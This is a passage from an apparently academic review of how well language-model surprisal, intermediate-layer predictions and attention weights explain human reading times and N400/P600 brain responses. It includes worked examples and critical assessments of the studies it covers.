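where $d$ measures how much $w$ and $x$ differ in spelling and meaning, $\lambda$ sets how closely the reader attends to the input, and $Z$ makes the beliefs add up to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the reader ignores the page and keeps the prior expectation. As $\lambda$ grows, the belief settles on the literal word.

Levy had shown that the whole shift from expectation to literal word, measured by relative entropy, equals surprisal. Li and Futrell divide that shift at the quick interpretation:

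$$A = D(q \,\|\, p), \qquad B = -\log p(x) - A.$$

They call $A$ shallow surprisal and $B$ deep surprisal, and propose that the N400 is proportional to $A$ and the P600 to $B$.

Suppose a reader sees that a storyteller turned an incident into "an amusing antidote". Say that GPT-2 gives "anecdote" a probability of 1/2 and "antidote" 1/1,024, that the similarity factor $e^{-\lambda d}$ for "anecdote" is 1/16, and that all other words are too different to matter. The weights are then 1/32 for "anecdote" and 1/1,024 for "antidote", so the quick interpretation is "anecdote" with a probability of 32/33. The shift to this interpretation, $A$, is only about 1.1 bits. The surprisal of "antidote" is 10 bits, so $B$ is about 8.9 bits, which predicts a small N400 and a large P600. If the word were "hearse", also with a probability of 1/1,024 but with no expected word resembling it, nearly all 10 bits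 would go into $A$, and the prediction would be a large N400 and a small P600.

The next table gives Li and Futrell's averages for several kinds of sentence, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). $A$ and $B$ don't add up to the GPT-2 column because the researchers calculated them over a short list of candidate interpretations.

| Example | Response in people | GPT-2 surprisal | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
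| The dusty tabletop was devouring | N400 | 9.42 | 4.56 | 0.33 |
| The hearty meal was devouring | P600 | 8.72 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| an amusing hearse | N400 | 8.74 | 4.74 | 0.21 |
| an amusing antidote | both | 8.49 | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| which waitress the customer had served | P600 | 5.49 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| which customer the waitress had served | control | 5.50 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

GPT-2's surprisal is nearly the same for the tabletop and the meal, but people respond to them differently depending on whether a small correction would make sense of the sentence. It would for the meal, which can be devoured, but not for the tabletop.

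The sentences that reverse the roles of waitress and customer are harder to explain. People show a P600 and no clear N400, as if they first took the waitress to be serving. GPT-2 gives "served" the same surprisal in both versions, so surprisal alone correctly predicts no N400 but fails to predict the P600. Splitting the surprisal predicts the P600 but also some N400, which Li and Futrell attribute to GPT-2's insensitivity to reversed roles. A different model might not make this mistake. The older recurrent networks in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) matched the N400 in most of eleven experiments. For the "hearty meal" sentences, though, their surprisal was significantly higher than for the control while the N400 was not significantly larger, as Michaelov and colleagues recount in *Strong Prediction*.

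Li and Futrell also tested the split on single-trial data from three experiments. $A$ predicted the N400 in all three, and $B$ predicted the P600 in two. $B$ failed in the experiment that swapped words across a clause boundary, where GPT-2 again seemed insensitive to the change. Ordinary surprisal predicted the N400 in two experiments and the P600 in none.

The main objection is that the researchers were free to choose $\lambda$ separately for each experiment. They did so by looking at which simulated pattern resembled the human one, and the values ranged from 0.6 to 2. They reply that people plausibly read more or less closely depending on the task and on how many odd sentences they see. That is reasonable, but it doesn't determine $\lambda$ in advance. In the model's favour, the researchers nearly always used one $\lambda$ for all the conditions of an experiment, so they couldn't adjust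 it for each sentence type.

The researchers generated the candidate interpretations by showing GPT-3 four examples and asking it to correct each sentence. One example was the "hearty meal" sentence, which represents a condition they then simulated. They report similar results with other ways of generating candidates.

GPT-2 supplied the expectations and part of the measure of difference, GPT-3 supplied the corrections, and the researchers combined them with a formula. This success therefore isn't evidence that GPT-2 itself works in two stages.

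### What a claim about stages has to predict

Some models do include these stages. *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* describes a small network with one layer for retrieving a word's meaning and another for integrating it into the sentence. The predicted N400 is the change in the retrieval layer, and the predicted P600 is the change in the integration layer. Li and Futrell cite Ettinger's (2018) objection that an earlier network of this kind no longer produced the human pattern when the training data contained different proportions of who does what to whom. The pattern may therefore have come from the training examples as much as from the two layers.

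Transformers are not designed with such layers, so a researcher who claims that a transformer first retrieves meanings and later integrates them must name two internal quantities, $E$ for the early stage and $L$ for the late one. On the menu stories, $E$ should be equal for the two restaurant stories and higher for the apartment, while $L$ should be low when John enters the restaurant and higher in the other two stories. For the tourist, $E$ should stay the same across the three verbs while $L$ rises in steps. For the axe, $E$ should vary with both the verb and the clause, and $L$ only with the verb.

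The researcher should choose the layers and formulas before looking at the brain data and use the same ones in all three experiments. Swapping $E$ and $L$ should also make the predictions fail. In ordinary text, $E$ and $L$ would probably both rise at unexpected words, so either one might correlate with the N400 or the P600 even if the model had no separate stages.

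## Predictions read from a model's intermediate layers

A transformer's hidden states are the natural place to look for an early and a late quantity. Researchers can convert the vector after each layer into a next-word prediction and calculate a surprisal from it. They can then compare this surprisal with human data, as they do with the model's final surprisal.

### From a hidden state to a probability

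Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_k$ for what layer $k$ adds to it. In a network with $L$ layers, the final state is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k.$$

To make a prediction, the model rescales $h_L$ (an operation called LayerNorm, or LN), multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that gives every token a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The logit lens does the same to $h_\ell$, as if the later layers added nothing:

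$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big).$$

But the later layers may add much the same vector at every word, and the logit lens leaves that out. An early layer may also store its information in directions that $W_U$ never learned to read. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, corrected for both problems with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

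$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big).$$

They kept the model fixed and adjusted only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They didn't train the lens on the correct next word, because it might then have learned facts about English that the model lacks.

The choice of lens affects the predictions read from each layer. In GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability each token received at each layer with the average at the output. With the logit lens, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.007 bits on the same measure. In more than half the layers of two other models, the logit lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read. The tuned lens had much less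 bias. It also probably relies on much the same information as the model, because removing the directions that most influenced its output from the hidden states tended to have a large effect on the model's output too.

Take the word "companion" in "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", and an invented model with four layers:

| Read after | input vector | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 |
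|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "companion" | 1/8,192 | 1/4,096 | 1/1,024 | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| Surprisal in bits | 13 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

All five predictions come from the hidden states at "delightful". In the first layers, these states contain little information beyond "delightful" itself, which many words can follow. "Companion" becomes likely once attention has added information from "dog".

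### Better-fitting layers inside large models

Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated surprisal after every layer of 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters and tested each layer on 15 sets of human data. Tuned lenses were available for 14 of the models. For gaze durations and self-paced reading times, the final layer often fitted worse than any other. When the researchers compared the models by their best layers, large models generally fitted the data as well as small ones or better, so inverse scaling mostly disappeared, although it remained for the Maze times on Natural Stories.

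The next table gives some of their gains in fit for surprisal from the first, middle and last fifth of the layers, averaged over models and multiplied by 1,000. The filler sentences come from an older experiment.

| Human data | Logit lens, first | middle | last | Tuned lens, first | middle | last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
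| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.6 | 25.1 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| UCL, N400 | 57.5 | 14.0 | 32.3 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 12.9 | 14.0 |

Kuribayashi and colleagues match fast human responses with early layers and slow ones with late layers. The two Natural Stories rows are their best evidence because they use the same text and differ only in the task.

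The UCL N400 results are a problem for this account. The first fifth of the layers fits best with the logit lens, but the last fifth fits best with the tuned lens. Both lenses are applied to the same vectors, so the difference comes from the lens. When the analysis includes only words at the end of a clause or sentence, the last fifth fits best with both. Late layers also fit gaze durations on the filler sentences better, although gaze duration is a fast measure. In data from an N400 experiment by Wlotko and Federmeier, the first fifth fits best with either lens. Kuribayashi and colleagues also tried the P600 and second-pass reading times from the UCL corpus but could not confirm the pattern. These responses come later than the N400 and first-pass gaze duration, so they should have been good cases for it.

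The researchers support the general trend with a regression over 15,833 combinations of dataset, model and layer, in which deeper layers were relatively better at predicting the N400 and Maze times than gaze duration. This evidence is weaker than 15,833 independent results would be, because neighbouring layers give similar surprisals, as do models from the same family, and all the combinations reuse the same 15 sets of human data.

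The comparison of large and small models also has a selection problem. The researchers picked each model's best layer after seeing how well every layer fitted the data. The models had between 6 and 64 layers, and those with more layers had more chances of a good result. The researchers reply that the finding doesn't depend on a few layers that fitted well by chance, because about 80 per cent of the internal layers in large models typically beat the best final-layer result from the same family.

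A stricter test is to choose the layer using some texts and try it on others. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, did this with people reading 12 encyclopedic texts in English as a second language, choosing a layer on 11 texts and predicting gaze durations on the twelfth. Across 12 recent models and two groups of readers, the chosen layer predicted better than the final one in 21 of 24 comparisons. But in the most favourable case, the average error fell only from about 8.9 to 8.7 per cent. Internal layers do improve predictions of how long people look at words in a new text, but by too little to matter much.

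### Does depth stand for time or for context?

Layers differ in how much context they use. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles surprisal based on the previous word alone, and that the resemblance weakens steadily with depth. They take this to mean that early layers share the limits of human working memory. It could also mean that the early layers of a large model only approximate word-pair statistics. Michaelov and Levy, who argue that reading times mostly reflect short word sequences like these, point out that adding single-word and word-pair statistics to a regression helps more when the surprisal comes from a better model. Kuribayashi and colleagues controlled for word frequency but not for word pairs, so some of the early layers' advantage may come from word-pair statistics, which can be computed without a transformer.

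Garden-path sentences help to separate time from context, because the misleading word is usually several words back. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the self-paced reading data that Huang and colleagues had collected from 2,000 people. They repeated the earlier test with surprisal from every layer of 19 models. As before, they used ordinary filler sentences to estimate how many milliseconds of reading time correspond to each bit of surprisal. The test sentences covered five constructions, including relative clauses and ambiguous attachments.

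Early layers predicted almost no slowdown. Later layers predicted more, but every layer of every model still underestimated the human effect. The early layers probably failed because they use only a word or two of context. The words just before "remained" are the same in "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" and its control, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", so a layer with that little context can't tell the sentences apart.

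The researchers also measured how well each layer's surprisal fitted the reading times around the critical word. In the misleading sentences, the fit improved with depth in 88 of 95 combinations of model and construction. In the controls, it mostly worsened with depth. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between depth and fit was 0.88 in the misleading "fed" sentences and −0.83 at the same words in the controls.

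Self-paced reading times fit early layers in Natural Stories and late layers in garden-path sentences, although the task is the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that layer depth tracks the speed of the human response. The two sets of sentences differ in how much context the reader needs. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people usually process sentences shallowly and switch to deeper processing when a sentence causes difficulty. They acknowledge that the main obstacle to finding this switch in a transformer is that it applies all its layers to every word, whether or not the sentence is causing difficulty.

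They tried to capture the switch by measuring how much a prediction changes between the first layer and the last. The most successful measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Adding it to a regression with final-layer surprisal improved the fit for some constructions. But the measures predicted slowdowns of less than 10 milliseconds and were no more useful around the critical words than elsewhere. The measures seem to predict reading time moderately well in general, with no special connection to reanalysis.

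Hayakawa and Saggion looked for differences between readers. They compared the quarter of their participants with the highest scores on a vocabulary test with the quarter with the lowest. For each group and model they calculated the average depth of the layers that predicted reading times, weighted by fit gain:

$$\mathrm{PD} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\,\Delta\mathrm{LL}_k}{N \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Delta\mathrm{LL}_k}.$$

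For first-pass gaze duration, this predictive depth was greater for the low-vocabulary group in 10 of 12 models, by an average of 0.024. For total gaze duration, which includes rereading, the average difference was 0.003. The depth was greater for total gaze duration than for first-pass duration, by 0.050 in the high-vocabulary group and 0.030 in the low-vocabulary group.

Hayakawa and Saggion propose that readers who know fewer words rely on context sooner. That is plausible, but the differences are small. In a model with 32 layers, a difference of 0.024 is less than one layer. All 12 models were tested on the same readers and texts, so the results are not 12 independent tests. Hayakawa and Saggion used only the logit lens, and they warn against equating particular layers with stages of human cognition.

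### Predicting reading times from whole vectors

Surprisal reduces each hidden state to one number. A regression can instead use every number in the hidden state as a predictor. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing for Reading Times* with mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. They used the Provo corpus and the English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish parts of MECO, and penalised large coefficients to limit overfitting.

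On Provo, the vectors from layer 2 reduced the squared error for gaze duration by 57 square milliseconds relative to the baseline, and surprisal reduced it by 40. For total reading time, surprisal reduced the error by 291 and the vectors by 198. This pattern, which looks like another match between early layers and early reading, is inconsistent across languages. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal predicted gaze duration better than the best layer's vectors did, and in Turkish the vectors made the predictions worse than the baseline. In English MECO and in Hebrew, the vectors predicted total reading time better than surprisal did.

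Tsipidi and colleagues also calculated surprisal with the logit lens and found the opposite trend across layers. For gaze duration in the two English datasets, logit-lens surprisal fitted best at layer 24, the last one, while the vectors fitted best at layers 2 and 5. They point out that a regression on raw vectors and a projection into the vocabulary extract different information. The two methods also use different positions. Surprisal for "companion" comes from the state at "delightful", whereas the vector predictors come from the state at "companion". In the early layers, that state still contains a lot of information about the current word, and a regression could use this to recover much of what makes the word quick or slow to recognise. The early vectors may therefore fit well for reasons that have little to do with prediction.

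Tsipidi and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether untrained versions of their models, with random weights, would predict reading times as well. They shuffled the reading times instead, which rules out chance associations but not the possibility that any distinctive vector for each word would work.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) ran this control in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. They started with the final-layer vectors of 25 trained models with up to 66 billion parameters. Larger models predicted the human data better in three of five datasets. But larger models also had longer vectors, ranging from 768 to 9,216 numbers across the 25 models, so the regression had more predictors.

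The researchers then compared trained Pythia models with the same models before training, using vectors from four depths. Vectors from larger untrained models also predicted the human data better, except on one fMRI dataset, where this held at only one depth. The advantage of trained over untrained models shrank with size in all 20 combinations of dataset and depth, and the decrease was significant in 14. On Provo and both fMRI datasets, this advantage fell to about zero once the models had a few billion parameters.

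Random networks can do this because they mix the current word with earlier ones in thousands of arbitrary ways, and some of the mixtures happen to be useful. Engineers call this technique reservoir computing. There may also be a simpler reason for the result on the reading data. The baseline included only a word's position in the sentence, not its length or frequency, so untrained vectors could help just because they differ from word to word.

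Lin and colleagues' results aren't enough to support their suggestion that large models may be badly misaligned with human sentence processing. If thousands of random predictors already account for what a linear regression can explain, the trained vectors can add little even if they contain something humanlike. But the control with random predictors does show that a good fit from a large model's vectors is poor evidence that the model learned anything humanlike. Surprisal from a single layer is less vulnerable to this objection because it adds only one number per word, whatever the model's size.

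### Where a prediction changes

Each analysis so far has used one layer for a whole dataset. Another approach is to track how the model's prediction for a single item changes across layers, and to use those changes to predict how difficult people find that item.

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used the logit lens to compare the right answer to a question with a tempting wrong one at every layer of 18 language models. For example, people asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield. OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters typically favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the right one later. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, while the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, favoured the right one throughout.

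They then added measures of how the model's prediction changed across layers, such as the layer after which the right answer stayed ahead, to regressions that already included the final layer's probabilities and entropy. In many cases the measures improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times, typing corrections or mouse movements. The tasks included naming capitals, classifying animals and judging syllogisms, but none was a reading task. The results varied widely, and many combinations of model and measure explained almost nothing.

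The same cause could produce this result in people and models even if they process the question differently. Chicago appears in text far more often than Springfield, which could slow down a person and delay the right answer in a network for unrelated reasons. Hu and colleagues say they compare summaries of the two processes and don't match particular layers to particular moments in a person's response.

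Riccio and Maturo's study of late-settling words applies the idea to reading. Their measure, resolution depth or $D$, is the average depth of the changes in a word's surprisal, weighted by their size. If $s_i$ is the surprisal after layer $i$ and $s_0$ the surprisal from the input vector, then

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac12}{L}.$$

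For "companion" in the invented model, the surprisals are 13, 12, 10, 6 and 5 bits, so the changes are 1, 2, 4 and 1. The steps lie at depths 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, which makes $D = 4.25/8 \approx 0.53$. Another word could go from 13 bits to 7, 6, 5 and 5. It starts and ends at the same surprisals but has a $D$ of only 0.22, because most of the change happens in the first layer.

The tests used 81,957 words from eight English corpora and ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. The regression already contained word length, frequency, word-pair surprisal, final surprisal, entropy, the total change across layers and surprisal from the best single internal layer. The researchers chose that layer using only the training data, which avoids the selection problem. Adding $D$ for the current and previous word produced a gain of 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.40), about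 2 per cent of the 12.05 thousandths that final surprisal had added to the baseline.

Among words with similar final surprisal, those that settle late are slightly shorter and more frequent than those that settle early. In OneStop, the late-settling words often begin a phrase, such as "and", "in" and "to". Much of the slowdown in reading occurs on the next word.

Two controls test whether the effect comes from how the prediction changes from layer to layer. When the researchers put the intermediate layers in random order and recalculated $D$, the gain disappeared (−0.016). Four untrained networks also showed no gain (−0.03). Tuned lenses exist only for trained models, so this second control used the logit lens, which gave a gain of 0.22 in trained models. Almost all of that gain came from the step between the input vector and the first layer, and without that step it was 0.01. The second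 control therefore provides little evidence about the later layers, which matter more with the tuned lens.

The pooled gain counts every word equally, which hides large differences between corpora. GPT-2's gain comes almost entirely from OneStop and Pythia's from Natural Stories. On GECO, the largest corpus, most models gained almost nothing. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight corpora as a random sample of possible corpora, the average gain was 0.07 (p = 0.37), with an interval from −0.42 to 0.56, so adding $D$ could easily make predictions worse in a new corpus.

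This is partly because estimating each extra coefficient in a regression adds error to its predictions on unseen data, even if the predictor is useful. The shuffled version of $D$ adds the same number of coefficients, so subtracting its result removes most of the effect of that error. The difference was positive in seven of the eight corpora and averaged 0.23 (p = 0.016). $D$ therefore seems to carry some information about reading times, though often too little to offset the error from estimating its coefficients. The published tuned lenses add further uncertainty, since a later version of the paper that introduced them describes them as severely undertrained.

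### Layers as estimates and layers as stages

The layerwise results support the claim that intermediate predictions carry information about human effort that the final prediction lacks, but not the stronger claim that the order of the layers mirrors stages of human processing. The best evidence for the stronger claim is $D$, because it depends on when a prediction changes, but it has a simpler explanation.

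Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for their result. One is that a word takes more effort to read when predicting it takes more computation, which would be a real parallel between the model's depth and the reader's effort. The other, which doesn't assume any stages of processing, is that no single layer's predictions match a human reader's expectations, and $D$ helps because it combines several layers into a better estimate.

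For a word whose surprisal falls at every step, $D$ depends only on the first value, the last value and the average:

$$D = \frac{\bar{s} - s_L}{s_0 - s_L}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average surprisal over the depth of the network, with the first and last values given half weight. For "companion" it is 9.25 bits, and $(9.25 - 5)/(13 - 5)$ gives 0.53 again. Swapping the values at the intermediate layers would leave this average unchanged, so a predictor that ignores their order can predict much of what an order-dependent one can.

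Without $D$, average surprisal improved predictions by 0.14 thousandths of a nat. Adding $D$ improved them by a further 0.10 thousandths, which was not significant (p = 0.067). The shuffling control doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because the gain would vanish under either. A shuffled trajectory goes up and down, so its $D$ no longer reflects the average.

Timing is also an obstacle, because surprisal from any layer, including the last, comes from processing that ends before the model receives the word. Late layers may use the kind of context that slower human responses also depend on, but this processing can't correspond to what a reader does in the 600 milliseconds after seeing "companion".

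Words whose surprisal rises with depth could help to decide between the two accounts. "Remained" may be one, if its surprisal after "the lamb" is low in early layers and higher in later ones. A late rise means a low average surprisal across layers, because the word looks likely through most of the network, whereas a late fall means a high average. Suppose researchers match words with rising surprisal on their first and last values. Readers should slow down more at the words that change late if late computation itself takes them time, but more at the words that change early if $D$ merely stands in for average surprisal.

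## Attention weights, memory retrieval and human gaze

The surprisal of "remained" comes from a prediction the model makes before it receives the word, but the model computes the attention weights at "remained" afterwards. Some researchers therefore compare attention with how readers retrieve earlier words from memory, and others compare it with where readers look. These processes differ, since a reader can remember the subject of a sentence without looking back at it.

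### Finding the subject of a verb

Both of these sentences are ungrammatical:

- The key to the cabinet were rusty.
- The key to the cabinets were rusty.

People nevertheless read "were" faster in the second sentence. Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction and usually explain it with cue-based retrieval. According to this theory, readers can keep only one to three items in mind at once, so at a verb they have to retrieve its subject from memory. The verb supplies cues, here "subject" and "plural", and readers retrieve the item that matches them best. In the first sentence, "key" matches one cue and "cabinet" matches neither. In the second, "key" matches "subject" and "cabinets" matches "plural". Readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake, miss the error and so don't slow down trying to repair it. Timkey and Linzen (2023) adopt this explanation, one of several that psycholinguists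 have proposed, in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*.

In grammatical sentences, competition between similar nouns can slow reading instead. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Van Dyke (2002). People read "was complaining" more slowly after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse". In the slower version, "warehouse" is also a subject, so two nouns match the cue.

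Attention involves a similar kind of matching. At position $i$, an attention head calculates a query vector $q_i$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. If the vectors contain $d$ numbers, the weight on position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

*Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (Ryu and Lewis, 2021) proposes a parallel between attention in GPT-2 and human memory retrieval, in which the query corresponds to the retrieval cues and the keys to the features of items in memory. A plural noun like "cabinets" lowered GPT-2's surprisal at a wrongly plural verb, much as it shortens people's reading times, and attention was more spread out when a similar noun was present. Memory theorists have to choose features such as "plural"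 by hand, whereas GPT-2 learned its queries and keys only from predicting the next word. But Ryu and Lewis predicted reading times from surprisal and used attention only to interpret the model.

### Attention entropy

To measure how spread out attention is, Ryu and Lewis used its entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}.$$

Suppose that at "were" a head divides its attention among the four words "key to the cabinets":

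| Pattern | key | to | the | cabinets | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Two nouns compete | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.14 |
| Diffuse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Entropy doesn't depend on which word gets the attention, so a head that wrongly put 0.97 on "cabinets" would also have an entropy of 0.24 bits. Entropy also has no simple link to reading time. If higher entropy means harder retrieval and slower reading, it could explain the example with the resident and the warehouse. But if "cabinets" makes attention at "were" more diffuse, entropy rises in the sentence that people read faster.

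Ryu and Lewis also relied on one head that specialises in linking verbs to subjects. Oh and Schuler (2022) wanted a measure for ordinary text, so in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* they added up the entropies of all the heads in the top layer of GPT-2 small. They left out each word's attention to itself and divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of preceding tokens, which makes the three values in the table 0.12, 0.57 and 1. They also adjusted the weights for the size of the vectors being weighted, because in GPT-2 a token with a large weight can contribute almost nothing to the head's output.

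An increase of one standard deviation in this measure added 6.87 milliseconds to self-paced reading time on Natural Stories, compared with 2.56 for GPT-2 surprisal in the same regression. The measure had no reliable effect on the Dundee eye-tracking data. A second measure, the total change in attention weights from one word to the next, added 6.59 milliseconds on Natural Stories and 1.05 on Dundee, where surprisal added 3.81.

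The Natural Stories effects are large, but part of them may come from how GPT-2 splits words. When a word consisted of several tokens, Oh and Schuler added up the tokens' entropies. Adding surprisals is justified because token probabilities multiply, but this reasoning doesn't apply to entropies. For each head, the sum can reach 2 for a two-token word but only 1 for a one-token word. The measure therefore partly reflects the number of tokens, which tends to be higher for rare, long words. The regression included word length and frequency but not the number of tokens.

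Yoshida and colleagues added up entropies in the same way, but used a stricter baseline that included the frequencies of two- and three-word sequences. Attention entropy from a standard transformer still improved the fit to 724,883 reading times from Natural Stories by 35.2 log-likelihood units, and entropy from a Transformer Grammar improved it by 96.3. A Transformer Grammar builds a grammatical tree as it processes a sentence and replaces each finished phrase with a single vector, so later words attend to the phrase as a whole instead of its individual words. Each measure also improved the fit when the other was already included.

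Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people retrieve both phrases and individual words. However, in the main analysis they gave the Transformer Grammar the correct tree for each sentence, which readers have to work out as they go, though using several candidate trees from a parser gave similar results. The effects were small, at 2.91 milliseconds per standard deviation for the Transformer Grammar and 1.77 for the standard transformer, compared with an average reading time of 335 milliseconds.

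### One retrieval or 144?

If each attention head performs a retrieval, GPT-2 small performs 144 at every word, because it has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. Cue-based theories allow only one or two. Timkey and Linzen also found one head in GPT-2 that was sensitive to a distracting noun that matched the verb in number but not to one that matched it in meaning, and another head that showed the reverse. It isn't obvious how to combine such heads into a single measure of difficulty.

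They therefore built a recurrent network with only one attention head and tested it on an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2022). Participants memorised a verb, then judged whether it could continue a phrase. "Cuts" is a poor continuation of "The drawer with the knife really", since drawers don't cut, but people accepted it more often there than after "The drawer with the handle really". Timkey and Linzen predicted the rate at which people would reject a verb from the subject's share of the attention to the two nouns:

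$$\frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{other noun}}}.$$

This share fell when the other noun matched the verb in number or meaning, and the two effects were additive, as they were in people. But when neither feature matched, people rejected 75 to 90 per cent of the faulty verbs, while the network predicted 53 to 56 per cent. The network spread its attention over many earlier words instead of concentrating it on one. Surprisal from the network and from GPT-2 also reproduced the direction of the human effects, so the experiment doesn't show that a one-head memory is needed to explain them.

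### Agreement errors in transformers and people

A theory of agreement attraction also has to explain where it doesn't occur. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters against self-paced reading experiments by Wagers and colleagues (2009). In those experiments, people showed attraction only when a singular subject had a wrongly plural verb.

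In sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", all eleven models predicted the attraction effect, with "posters" lowering the surprisal of "were" by an average of 2.4 bits. Most also predicted a smaller effect for wrongly singular verbs, which the readers didn't show. But none of the models reproduced the human pattern in relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote". Ten of the eleven predicted faster reading of a correct plural verb when the distracting noun was singular, although cue-based theory allows only a slowdown there.

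The estimates also suggest that transformers are less prone to these errors than people. After "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly", the average surprisal was about 5.4 bits for "was" and 10.4 for "were", which makes "was" roughly 30 times as probable. With "poster" in the singular, the ratio was about 150. The plural noun weakened the models' preference for the correct verb but left it strong. In the experiment with the drawers, people accepted 10 to 25 per cent of the faulty verbs even when the other noun matched neither feature. This comparison is only rough, because judging a verb and assigning it a probability are different tasks.

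Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that people make attraction errors when they write, so transformers may have learned the errors from text. A model could then reproduce them without cue-based retrieval. Cue-based retrieval may not be the right account of people either. Yadav, Smith and Vasishth (2021), in *Is similarity-based interference caused by lossy compression*, found that models with a distorted memory of the sentence matched human agreement data better than the existing cue-based model did. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, trained transformers whose attention to a word depended on the content of the words in between. These models fitted reading times better than other memory-limited versions, but not significantly better than a standard transformer.

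### Fitting gaze with 144 weights

Most comparisons with gaze use BERT or similar transformers, which take in the whole text at once and process each word using the words after it as well as those before it. These comparisons therefore test whether a model gives the most weight to the words readers look at most, not whether it processes words in the same order as readers.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, recorded people's eye movements while they read a passage to answer a question they had already seen. The researchers used 800 passages, each with its own question, and gave the same task to BERT and two related models. These models choose an answer using a special summary token, and each of their 144 attention heads gives every word in the passage a weight when updating that token. A linear regression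 on all 144 weights predicted total reading times with a correlation of about 0.5. For an older network with a single weight per word, the correlation was about 0.1.

Having so many adjustable coefficients makes a good fit easier to obtain. With 1,000 words of data, 144 columns of random numbers would explain about 14 per cent of the variance by chance, a correlation of 0.38. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by using many more words and testing each regression on held-out data. But one head may respond to long words, another to punctuation and a third to the start of the passage, and the regression can add, subtract and scale them until the total resembles human reading times. The transformer doesn't combine its heads with those coefficients, so a high correlation shows only that the attention weights jointly contain information related to reading time.

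Much of that information was about familiar properties of the words. The correlation fell to about 0.3 once the researchers removed the effects of layout, word length, frequency and surprisal, and to about 0.2 once they also removed the effect of how relevant other people had judged each word to the question. The weights then explained about 4 per cent of the remaining variance. Weights from an untrained transformer would be a useful comparison, since Lin and colleagues found that even random networks can predict reading times when a regression uses enough of their numbers.

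Training the transformers on the task provides better evidence, because it does not change the number of coefficients. After they learned to answer the questions, their attention weights predicted reading times better for questions about details, but not for questions about the whole passage. When people read without knowing the question, this training made no difference. The task thus seems to affect attention weights and human reading in some of the same ways.

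### Matching gaze without explaining the model

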